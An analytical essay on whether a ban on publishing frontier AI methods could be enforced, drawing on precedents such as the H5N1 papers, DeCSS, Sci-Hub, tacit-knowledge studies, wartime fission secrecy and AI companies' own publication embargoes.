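### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Journals had a better chance of controlling publication in biology, where few researchers posted preprints in 2011. That summer, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted a paper on H5N1 to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. This bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Each group had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do.

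The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed both manuscripts. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments, including the mutations. The government passed the request to the journals but did not order them to comply. Both journals held the papers back, and their editors asked for a system for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them for public health. In January 2012, a group of 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in the experiments. The pause eventually lasted about a year.

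Nobody built the system for sharing the details. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that setting one up quickly would be impractical and that full publication, after a delay, would do more for public health. Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, and in March the American panel reversed its position, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to obtain an export license before sending his manuscript to *Science*, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the mutations included.

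Redaction delayed the two papers by about four and six months and permanently withheld nothing. Conditions were unusually good for withholding the details, with only two manuscripts, two cooperative journals and a danger that anyone could understand. But the case is weak evidence that journals could never withhold a method, because the panel changed its mind and there was no legal ban to show what would have happened if it hadn't. The dispute over who should receive the details would probably recur in machine learning, because engineers who secure AI systems or check whether a training run is legal would need to know the methods withheld from everyone else.

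### Attempts to remove code and data

Courts and companies have also tried to remove information after publication. DeCSS was a short program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, posted it in October 1999 after working on it with people he had met online. Film studios sued the American hacker magazine *2600*, and a federal judge ordered it to stop posting the program or knowingly linking to copies. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001. Opponents meanwhile printed the code on T-shirts, turned it into a poem and encoded it in a prime number. In 2004, a California appeals court threw out an order against another publisher in a separate case, partly because the material had spread so widely that it was probably no longer a trade secret. Norwegian courts had acquitted Johansen twice by then.

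The campaign against DeCSS failed completely to suppress it, and anyone who looked could still find a free program for copying DVDs. The campaign had more success at keeping large American companies from building a business on such programs. 321 Studios, an American company, sold popular DVD-copying software until a federal judge ruled against it in 2004, and it closed within months. In 2009 another judge blocked RealNetworks from selling a similar product.

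The AACS key, a 16-byte number that helped decrypt films on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, was even shorter than DeCSS. An internet forum user published it in February 2007. When the organization that managed the encryption sent removal demands that spring, the news site Digg deleted posts containing the number. Its users responded on May 1 by filling the front page with it, and Digg stopped deleting the posts the same day. Within days the key was on hundreds of thousands of web pages, most of which would probably never have carried it without the demands.

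The film industry could issue new discs that the published key did not open, though hackers soon found a way into those as well. A government enforcing a ban on methods would have no similar remedy, because nobody can change the mathematics of training so that a published optimizer stops working.

Sci-Hub is a website that distributes research papers without the publishers' permission. Alexandra Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan, founded it in 2011. American courts awarded the publishers Elsevier and the American Chemical Society nearly $20 million in 2017, but Elbakyan paid neither. The site lost several web addresses and moved to others. A study in the journal *eLife* estimated that by March 2017 it held about 69% of all scholarly articles and 85% of those in journals that charge readers.

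Sci-Hub largely stopped adding articles at the end of 2020, after publishers sued in India, where Elbakyan hoped to win a ruling that the site was legal. Millions of older papers stayed available. A machine learning ban would gain more from stopping new papers than from removing old ones, so this episode supports the case that a ban could be enforced. However, the interruption depended on one operator who chose to cooperate with a court.

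### What an obscure copy loses

Supporters of a publication ban can accept that copies will survive and still expect the ban to work. Researchers find methods through arXiv's daily listings, conference programs and recommendations from people they trust, none of which would lead them to an anonymous file on a foreign website. The file's author cannot put it on a résumé, which removes one of the main reasons to write it. Reviewers will not look for its mistakes, and other laboratories will not publicly repeat its experiments.

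The large number of AI-written papers strengthens this reply, because it would make the few methods worth trying even harder to find on an unmoderated site. Sci-Hub's readers don't have this problem because they usually arrive with the title of a paper that a journal has reviewed and other researchers have cited. Those papers come from a legal publishing system, which banned methods would not have.

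*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the best available guess at the combined effect. Scher expects that making frontier AI research a crime would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, through fear of punishment, social stigma and lost investment. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. The estimate is for a ban on the research itself, so a ban on publication alone would presumably have a smaller effect.

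Muon shows that peer review, at least, is unnecessary. Jordan replaced it with a public contest in which anyone could check the result. A ban would make such a contest illegal too, but participants could run a small one in a private chat group and credit results to pseudonyms. They would reach fewer people and find it harder to attract companies that could test the winning methods on large models.

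Obscurity can slow a field of thousands of researchers who read in their spare hours and follow one another's work. It offers less protection against a secret government program, which could pay people or use AI agents to search foreign websites and test whatever looked promising. Scher points out that officials enforcing a ban could search too, because some violators will publish openly for ideological reasons. He proposes that inspectors monitor public AI research much as the International Atomic Energy Agency studies scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. A forbidden paper might then lead the authorities to its author even if they could not remove it.

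### Platforms in countries outside an agreement

Most of the platforms in this section are under US jurisdiction, and many of the alternatives are Chinese. Alibaba runs ModelScope, a site for sharing models, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences runs a preprint server called ChinaXiv. The agreement that Scher and his colleagues at MIRI drafted in 2025 depends on both governments joining, so if it came into force, their laws would cover the sites that researchers use most. If only one government joined, researchers could still publish on the other country's well-known platforms.

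Smaller countries outside the agreement could still host copies. Members could ask internet providers to block a foreign site, as courts in several countries have done with Sci-Hub, but users can get around a block with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. If a site is encrypted, a provider can generally see that a person is visiting it but not which page they are reading, so it has to block the whole site to block one page. China blocked all of GitHub in January 2013 and restored access within days after Chinese programmers complained that they needed it for their work.

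A foreign host would therefore be most useful to a banned author if it also carried a lot of lawful material that members needed. Members could easily block a site devoted to forbidden machine learning, and visiting it would attract attention. Blocking a general code host would be much harder if the student's optimizer were one of millions of otherwise ordinary projects there.

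## Practitioners and the knowledge that is not written down

Blocking a website has no effect on people who already know a method. The student's colleagues would remember that her optimizer worked even if they forgot its constants, and engineers at the large AI companies know many unpublished methods. How much this weakens a ban depends on how many such people there are and whether they would keep their skill once they could no longer legally practice it.

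### Counting the practitioners

In their notes on verifying a research ban, Scher and colleagues estimate that hundreds of people are critical to frontier AI development. Their evidence is a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget that a frontier model requires. *Article IX*, from the website version of the If Anyone Builds It treaty, relies on the same interview. Mealha (2026) gives a similar figure in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, writing that perhaps only a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale. But Luan was describing the people he would put in charge of a very expensive project, and a government that couldn't hire any of them might settle for someone less proven.

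The next group is the technical staff of the leading AI companies, about 5,000 people. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors credited on six models: 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Scher and colleagues raised the figure to 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to be included, and other companies may also have skilled staff. Almost half of the estimate is an allowance for people they could not count. An engineer who changed companies may also appear on two lists, and the companies have kept hiring since.

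Company headcounts would not give a much better answer. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of them, warns that they are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI employees. The companies also report their numbers so irregularly that Epoch AI had to extrapolate recent figures for OpenAI and Anthropic from past growth. Many of the new employees are not researchers. Epoch AI's analysis of job postings found that sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's open positions and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

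For the wider research community, Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but they give no source. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports about 101,000 attendances at major conferences in 2025, including 26,380 at NeurIPS. A researcher who went to three conferences is counted three times. The total also includes robotics conferences and people who watched online, whom organizers find hard to count. The three main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, together had about 45,000 attendances. None of these figures include researchers who read the papers without attending.

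The largest group is people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are millions or tens of millions of them, citing the 8 million users that Hugging Face had in April 2025 and the 4.8 million people who had taken Andrew Ng's introductory machine learning course. Hugging Face (2026) has since reported 13 million users. But opening an account takes no skill, and about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each. Scher and colleagues also count about a million employees at the main chip and hardware companies, but that figure includes all staff, even those in the phone businesses of Samsung and Huawei.

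The groups differ in what they could do if nobody published anything new. The table's last column is a judgment, since nobody has tested it.

| Group | Rough size | What it could do without new publications |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of frontier projects | Hundreds | Plan a frontier model from memory, using methods their companies never published, if someone supplied the chips |
| Technical staff at leading companies | About 5,000 | Rebuild a training system as a team, with each person knowing part of it |
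| Conference attendees | Tens of thousands | Invent methods and test them on a few chips, without knowing which would work at scale |
| People with basic knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Run and adapt open-weight models, follow a recipe such as nanochat, and keep copies of what is already public |

The contributor lists also show how large a team has to be. Moonshot credited 168 people with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek credited 199 with DeepSeek-V3, each less than 4% of the 5,000. Scher guesses that 1% to 10% of the effort would survive a research ban. If the same share of people carried on, that would be 50 to 500 of the 5,000. The upper figure is enough for two teams the size of DeepSeek's, but 500 people working illegally in several countries and hiding from the police would get much less done than 500 colleagues in an office with thousands of chips.

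### Small numbers and large ones

Optimists about enforcement cite the small counts because officials could plausibly keep track of a few thousand people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development and calls their skills rare. If one official could follow 20 researchers, an agency would need 250 officials for the 5,000 technical staff and 3,500 for the 70,000 conference attendees. Following 10 million people would take 500,000 officials, and no country would pay for that.

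Pessimists cite the large counts because anyone with basic knowledge can save a file and send it on. Even a government that knew everything about every frontier engineer could not retrieve a method that a million people had downloaded. The small counts of frontier engineers therefore matter most before a method becomes public and when someone tries to use it in a large training run. The large counts matter more for suppressing a method that is already public.

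In their count, the optimists also assume that important methods will come from people the authorities already know. That is reasonable for methods that need thousands of chips to test, but less so for a method like the one-constant change that let existing models read longer texts. That change came from a pseudonymous Reddit user, and an official assigned to follow the staff of six companies would have had no reason to notice them. The count would also be much less useful if AI systems took over most of the research, a possibility that Scher takes seriously.

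### What written instructions leave out

Far more people may have read about a method than can make it work. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called the missing part tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), uses the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers toward that side. For a given lean, the sharpness of the turn she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed, so at twice the speed she needs a turn only a quarter as sharp. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and memorizing it would not keep a beginner upright.

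Polanyi also described an imported machine for blowing light bulbs that he had seen in Hungary. It failed for a year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. He used such stories to support a philosophical argument and did not try to measure how common the problem was.

The British sociologist Harry Collins studied this unwritten knowledge in *The TEA Set* (1974). A Canadian defense laboratory had announced a new kind of powerful gas laser, the TEA laser, in 1970, and several British laboratories were trying to build copies. Collins interviewed the scientists and traced where each had got their information. None of them had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had a working laser, though others had such contact and still failed. Advice from a go-between who had never built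 one was not enough.

Some of the scientists withheld information from their competitors, but others didn't know what to pass on. For example, one wire in the circuit had to be short, and a builder who didn't know this could follow the circuit diagram correctly and still have a laser that didn't work. Visitors to a successful laboratory could copy the short wire without anyone explaining it.

Collins studied only a handful of laboratories, at a time when the laser was new. Within a few years a Canadian company, Lumonics, was selling TEA lasers, and its customers did not need to know about the wire. Manufacturers can build tacit knowledge into a product so that buyers benefit from the knowledge without having to learn it. Muon users benefited in a similar way when PyTorch included the correction to its step sizes.

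### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that textbooks are not enough to build a nuclear weapon. They were answering the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is in textbooks. Designers from the American weapons laboratories told them that a recruit needed about five years to become useful. The designers simulated explosions with computer programs that relied on approximations. Knowing when to trust the programs took judgment, which designers acquired by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results.

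MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that had copied the bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but Soviet scientists did not explode their version until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos during the war, but its own bomb project took from 1947 to 1952, longer than the original American one. These dates are weak evidence for the importance of skill, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

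MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if people stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, the designers would retire without training successors, and anyone who wanted the weapons would partly have to invent them again. They expected this to be easier than the first time, since people would already know a bomb was possible and would have much better computers.

An American experiment is a reason to doubt that the loss would be large. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory hired young physicists who had no experience with weapons and asked them to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. However, they did not have to build the bomb, and the scientists Collins studied had run into trouble when they tried to build something.

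The case of Fogbank, a classified material used in the US W76 warhead, is better evidence that a skill can disappear, though nobody intended to lose it. The United States stopped making Fogbank around the end of the Cold War. When it needed more in the 2000s, the old plant was gone, most of the people who had worked there had left, and the records were poor, as the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process, but the material came out wrong. Los Alamos later explained that the process had depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The people who first made Fogbank had not known the impurity was essential, and modern purification methods were removing it. The problem delayed work on the warhead by about a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. The country lost a skill by stopping production, but a determined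 government with a large budget recovered it.

### How often machine learning papers can be repeated

A machine learning researcher has an advantage over a laser builder because she can publish the program itself as well as a description of it, and the evidence suggests that this makes a great difference. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Odd Erik Gundersen and colleagues tried to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies. They gave up on eight because they could not get the data or the hardware. Of the other 22, they repeated six fully and five in part.

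Gundersen's team had at least partial success with six of the seven studies (86%) for which the original researchers had shared both code and data, and with five of the fifteen (33%) for which they had shared only data. The quality of the code's documentation made no noticeable difference, and even incomplete code helped. A ban that removed code from large platforms but missed some of the papers could therefore still make many methods harder to use.

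Direct contact seems to help too, as it did with the laser. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes Edward Raff's attempts to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5%. In 50 cases he wrote to the authors with questions, and he reproduced about 85% of the papers whose authors replied but only 4% of those whose authors did not. The replies may not account for the whole difference, because people whose results are sound may be more willing to answer. Most of the papers also described much smaller systems than today's language models.

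For a more recent test, *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI researchers divided the replication of 20 papers from ICML, a leading conference, into 8,316 small steps that a grader could check. People with doctoral training in machine learning then tried to replicate some of the papers without the original code. After 48 hours of work, the best attempts at three of the papers earned an average of 41% of the available credit. Because the score rewards partial progress and the participants were still improving, the result measures how long the work takes and does not show that they would have failed with more time.

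Some published results are unreliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), by Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues, retested recent methods for training models to solve mathematics problems, and many of the reported gains shrank or disappeared under consistent conditions. A popular test, the 2024 AIME competition, has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer raises a model's score by more than three percentage points. An outsider who relied on these papers could spend months on methods that did not help, while someone inside a large company might know from its internal tests which ones to ignore.

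These studies suggest that a skilled reader can repeat roughly one-third to two-thirds of results from the paper alone, whereas Collins found that no laboratory succeeded from written sources. Enforcers of a publication ban could not rely on tacit knowledge to protect a leaked paper, but they could expect many leaked papers to take readers weeks or months of extra work.

### Skill that travels and skill that fades

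Trained people can take many methods to a new employer without copying a file. Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, where they had worked on its Llama models. The three founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. By the end of September the company had released an open-weight model that outperformed a Meta model with almost twice as many parameters. Much of what they needed was public, and they had investors and chips, but five months would have been very little time for a team that had never trained a large language model. A publication ban would not have stopped them from using what they remembered, which a ban on the work itself would have had to do.

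Such people know, among other things, how to keep a large training run going. Meta trained a model called OPT-175B in 2021 and 2022 and published its engineers' logbook. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. Several times the model suddenly began to get worse, and they went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with smaller steps. Someone who reads the logbook can learn that this is a possible remedy, but a person who has seen both passing disturbances and collapses can more easily tell which one a bad hour of training signals.

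A ban that ended large training runs would stop people from practicing these skills, and a new generation would not learn them. But MIRI's November 2025 text would still allow applied research and small training runs. Engineers would go on writing and debugging training code and choosing step sizes, and many of those habits carry over to larger models. The skills most likely to fade are those that involve thousands of chips at once, which are also the hardest for a secret project to practice without attracting attention.

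Lost skill would probably come back faster in machine learning than in weapons design. A bomb designer had to wait for a test, and the United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992. A programmer who makes a mistake often finds out within minutes and can easily try again. The *DAPO* team had never seen inside DeepSeek's laboratory, but it made up a 17-point gap in less than two months by running experiments and watching what went wrong. Collins's scientists could not do that with a laser that produced no light, because a complete failure gave them few clues about its cause.

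The same speed would help less with a frontier model, for which a single full-scale experiment can take months. Tacit knowledge would therefore probably add to the delay from a ban, perhaps by years for the largest systems if enforcement lasted long enough for experienced staff to retire. For methods that run on a few chips, the added delay is more likely to be a few weeks or months.

### The physicists' silence

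Scientists have tried before to keep quiet about a discovery that many of their colleagues could understand and use. In January 1939, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the first evidence of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. A neutron sets off each split, so if a split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons might split further atoms in a chain reaction. That reaction could produce useful power or an enormous explosion.

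Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, feared that Germany would build a bomb. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was studying the same question, and suggested holding back the results. Enrico Fermi, who had recently arrived in New York from Italy, thought the precaution excessive but went along with it. The New York physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal to delay printing them. British colleagues were also willing to cooperate.

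Joliot's group, however, published its evidence for the new neutrons in *Nature* on March 18. When Szilard's allies sent a further appeal by cable, Joliot answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because American newspapers already had news of similar work in Washington. In a second cable, he said his opinion was "to publish now". The New York group then released its own papers. On April 22 *Nature* published the Paris group's estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, which was too high but clearly enough for a chain reaction. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, in Hamburg, wrote to the German war office about the possibility of a new explosive.

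Joliot's refusal alone ended the voluntary silence within about two months, even though far fewer laboratories did this work than now do machine learning. But Joliot risked nothing by publishing, and he would have lost credit by waiting. A legal ban would change the first incentive by making publication risky, at least in the countries that adopted it.

In 1940, after the war in Europe had started, the physicist Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organized a committee under the National Research Council to review papers on uranium before publication. Participation was voluntary. Journal editors sent manuscripts to the committee, and authors whose papers it held back kept their original submission dates so that they could still prove they had been first. In June 1940, as the system was taking shape, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published an important paper announcing that they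 had made element 93, the step before plutonium. Britain protested, and after that physicists largely withheld such work. Louis Turner's 1940 paper suggesting that ordinary uranium could yield a new nuclear fuel, which turned out to be plutonium, did not appear until 1946.

Withholding results may also have misled the German nuclear program. At Szilard's urging, Fermi did not publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbed very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured graphite that was probably impure and got a discouraging result. Germany relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered, since the cost of purifying graphite also influenced the decision. If it did matter, withholding a single measurement caused a useful delay, even though German physicists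 had the training to make that measurement correctly themselves.

But the missing papers were a clue. Georgy Flerov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. While serving in the air force in early 1942, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project. The government approved one later that year. Its spies in Britain had already provided more detailed evidence, so the letter may not have been decisive.

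Under a public ban on machine learning methods, silence would not be a clue in quite the same way, because everyone would know the reason for it. A narrow gap could still be informative. If papers about one kind of optimizer stopped appearing while the rest of the field kept publishing, a reader could guess that the subject was worth a closer look. Banning publication in whole areas of research would hide the important topic better, but it would suppress more harmless work.

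### Paying scientists to do other work

A halt would also leave some of the 5,000 technical staff without the work they had trained for, and a secret project might offer them jobs. Western governments had a similar worry after the Soviet Union collapsed, when many weapons scientists were earning very little or going unpaid. The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in 1994 with money from the United States, the European Union and Japan. If Anyone Builds It traces the center to the Nunn-Lugar program, an American effort to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the center as a precedent for tracking researchers' employment and for offering them incentives as well as threatening penalties.

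Scientists at former weapons institutes proposed civilian research projects to the center, often with a foreign partner. The sponsoring governments decided which projects to fund, and the center paid the scientists directly so that their institutes could not keep the money. Most participants worked on the projects part-time and kept their existing jobs. Tens of thousands of people took part over the years.

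Evaluations found some benefit but could not show how much. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Syria, Iran or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. This suggests that the grants helped, but the survey recorded only what people said they might do, and the scientists who won grants may have had less reason to leave even without them.

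American auditors were more concerned about what the sponsors did not know. In 2001 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) reported that the State Department lacked complete information on how many senior weapons scientists there were and where they worked. Russia had not given the department access to senior scientists at important institutes under the Ministry of Defense. Because the projects were part-time, a scientist could in principle spend half the week on a civilian grant and the rest on weapons. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the center, which later moved to Kazakhstan.

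The same approach would cost more for AI researchers, because grants as small as the center's would not tempt them. Paying the 5,000 researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year. Governments could probably pay less, because a halt would remove the lawful companies whose bidding has pushed salaries up, and many researchers would find jobs in permitted applications. The money would only make researchers less likely to sell what they know, not erase it, so it would help with delay and exclusion but could not guarantee suppression.

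Deciding whom to pay could be harder than finding the money. The US Department of Energy ran a related program for former Soviet weapons scientists. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office examined 97 of its projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists on them had never claimed weapons experience. An AI program limited to the few hundred project leaders would miss most of the people who could staff a team like DeepSeek's. A program open to anyone who had attended a conference would spend most of its budget on people a secret project was unlikely to recruit.

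## Leaks and independent rediscovery

A scientist who takes a government grant to do other work can still tell an old colleague what she knows, and the colleague might have worked it out anyway. The best evidence on how long methods stay secret despite leaks and rediscovery comes from AI companies, which have been hiding methods from one another for several years without any law requiring it.

### What companies have stopped publishing

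When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its long technical report omitted the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules, although Google researchers had published the transformer. *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) says the Financial Times reported the change in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that some papers now had to wait six months and that authors needed several approvals before publishing. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher's comment to the newspaper: "I cannot imagine us putting out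 the transformer papers for general use now."

The embargo is a small private publication ban meant to delay the spread of methods. Google's managers presumably thought rivals would not find most of these methods within six months, since otherwise the embargo would have gained Google little.

John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues looked for papers by all 317 AI companies that had reached a private valuation of more than $1 billion. More than half had never led a paper or preprint, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The researchers did not count blog posts or technical reports, which many companies now use to announce their models. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, explained that a drug company can patent a discovery and then publish it,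 while an AI company often gains little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the transformer, but other companies use it without paying.

Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what independent evaluators of their models could publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). A publication ban would therefore change less for Anthropic and OpenAI than for companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have described their methods in detail.

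### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a problem before answering. It published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more computing time per answer, but it did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

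DeepSeek previewed a similar model 69 days after OpenAI previewed o1. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, it released R1 with open weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1. Moonshot published its own reasoning model and a similar training method on the same day. In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, had published a simpler version of the method, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct.

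OpenAI probably kept its secret for longer than four months. In November 2023, Reuters reported that an internal OpenAI project called Q* could solve some mathematics problems. If that project led to o1, as many people later assumed, OpenAI had a head start of more than a year. Competitors then learned from the o1 announcement that reinforcement learning worked for this purpose and was worth a large budget. DeepSeek was also unusually well prepared, having published GRPO months earlier.

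It is also unclear whether DeepSeek found the same method. OpenAI has never published the one it used for o1, so outsiders can only compare the results. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Doing so could copy some of a model's ability without DeepSeek learning how OpenAI had produced it. DeepSeek later denied deliberately copying OpenAI's reasoning for R1.

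More recent estimates have the same limitation. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) write that cheaper open-weight models have matched expensive proprietary ones, often within a year. Scher puts the open-source community "perhaps several months behind the frontier" in its knowledge of methods. The size of the gap also depends on the test. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on a test with a maximum score, a developer with a fixed budget will eventually catch up with one whose spending keeps growing, as long as both benefit from better methods and chips. On a measure with no maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap may never close.

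### Hiring and theft

Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, as the founders of Mistral AI did. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体, in *三天内连失两位传奇*, described a series of leading Google researchers leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. California generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. British law is more permissive of such contracts, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind was paying some staff in Britain not to work for a rival for up to a year. Trade secret law forbids departing engineers to take confidential information but lets them use their general skills, and courts often struggle to separate the two.

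Courts can deal with stolen files more easily. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in 2022. He pasted their contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Over about a year he took thousands of pages on Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of those chips into one system. During that time he founded an AI company in China. Google discovered the copying in December 2023, prosecutors charged him the following March, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

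Ding stole the kind of material that a publication ban should protect best, but Google still took more than a year to notice. The files left evidence for a jury, but an engineer who explained GRPO to a new employer from memory would leave no such evidence.

### How much the secrets are worth

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much of the difference between language models comes from methods that one company has and others lack. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the computation used to train them. They then fitted the equation

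ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + P + D + E

Here y is a model's score, adjusted for guessing, and C is its training computation. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50% and has no upper limit. P is the same for all models released in the same period, and captures progress shared by the whole field. D is the same for all models from one developer, and E is the remainder for each model. β₀ is a constant, and β was estimated at 0.79, so a model that scored 50% would be expected to score about 69% with ten times the computation.

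The equation also shows how much computation an advantage is worth. Dividing P or D by β gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases. For the latest of the three periods in the study, P was 0.692 higher than for the earliest, and

10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5

so a developer in the earliest period would have needed 7.5 times the computation to match a typical model from the latest one. The same calculation gives DeepSeek a 2.3-fold advantage over small developers and Microsoft a 60-fold one. Models from the same company also differed widely. Among the ten main developers, models at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after the adjustments for company and period.

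Mertens and colleagues used the equation to break down both the improvement in the best model and the decrease in the size of the smallest model that could score at least 15%. The table gives each factor's contribution in log-odds.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small model: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training computation | Rose about 5,000-fold | Fell about 50-fold |
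| Effect of computation | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

The extra computation alone would have accounted for the whole improvement at the frontier. Computation accounts for 80% to 90% of the performance of frontier models, by the study's estimate. Company advantages mattered much more for the small models, contributing about as much as shared progress.

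The study does not test whether these advantages came from secrets that companies kept for years. Its equation gives each company one fixed value for the whole period, which means assuming that the advantage lasted. A company that lost every secret after six months but kept finding new ones would look the same as a company whose secrets never leaked. Under a ban on research, the first company would lose its advantage because it could no longer replace the methods that leaked.

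D also includes more than secret methods. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality data, good engineering and the use of a larger "teacher" model among the possible causes. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller version on 94 billion tokens. The study's estimate of Minitron's computation matches that training alone, so it apparently leaves out the much larger run that produced the original model. Some of the 50-fold saving therefore reflects this omission.

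The advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI over small developers are uncertain because they were not statistically significant in the full sample, and the computation figures for many of these companies' models are outside estimates. Excluding models with such estimates did not change the main pattern. The study excludes reasoning models, so it does not cover the method behind o1.

If these estimates are roughly right, a frontier developer with fewer chips than a competitor could make up little of the difference by learning the competitor's methods. That supports proposals that put chip controls first. But methods mattered most for small models, which are also the easiest to train below a compute threshold, so a publication ban would be most useful where chip controls are weakest.

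### Multiple discovery

A company that prevents every leak can still lose its secret if someone else has the same idea. The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery, in which people find the same thing independently, is the usual pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries. Two people or groups had made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, and four or more in 34. Because they studied only multiple discoveries, their figures do not show how often a discovery has only one finder.

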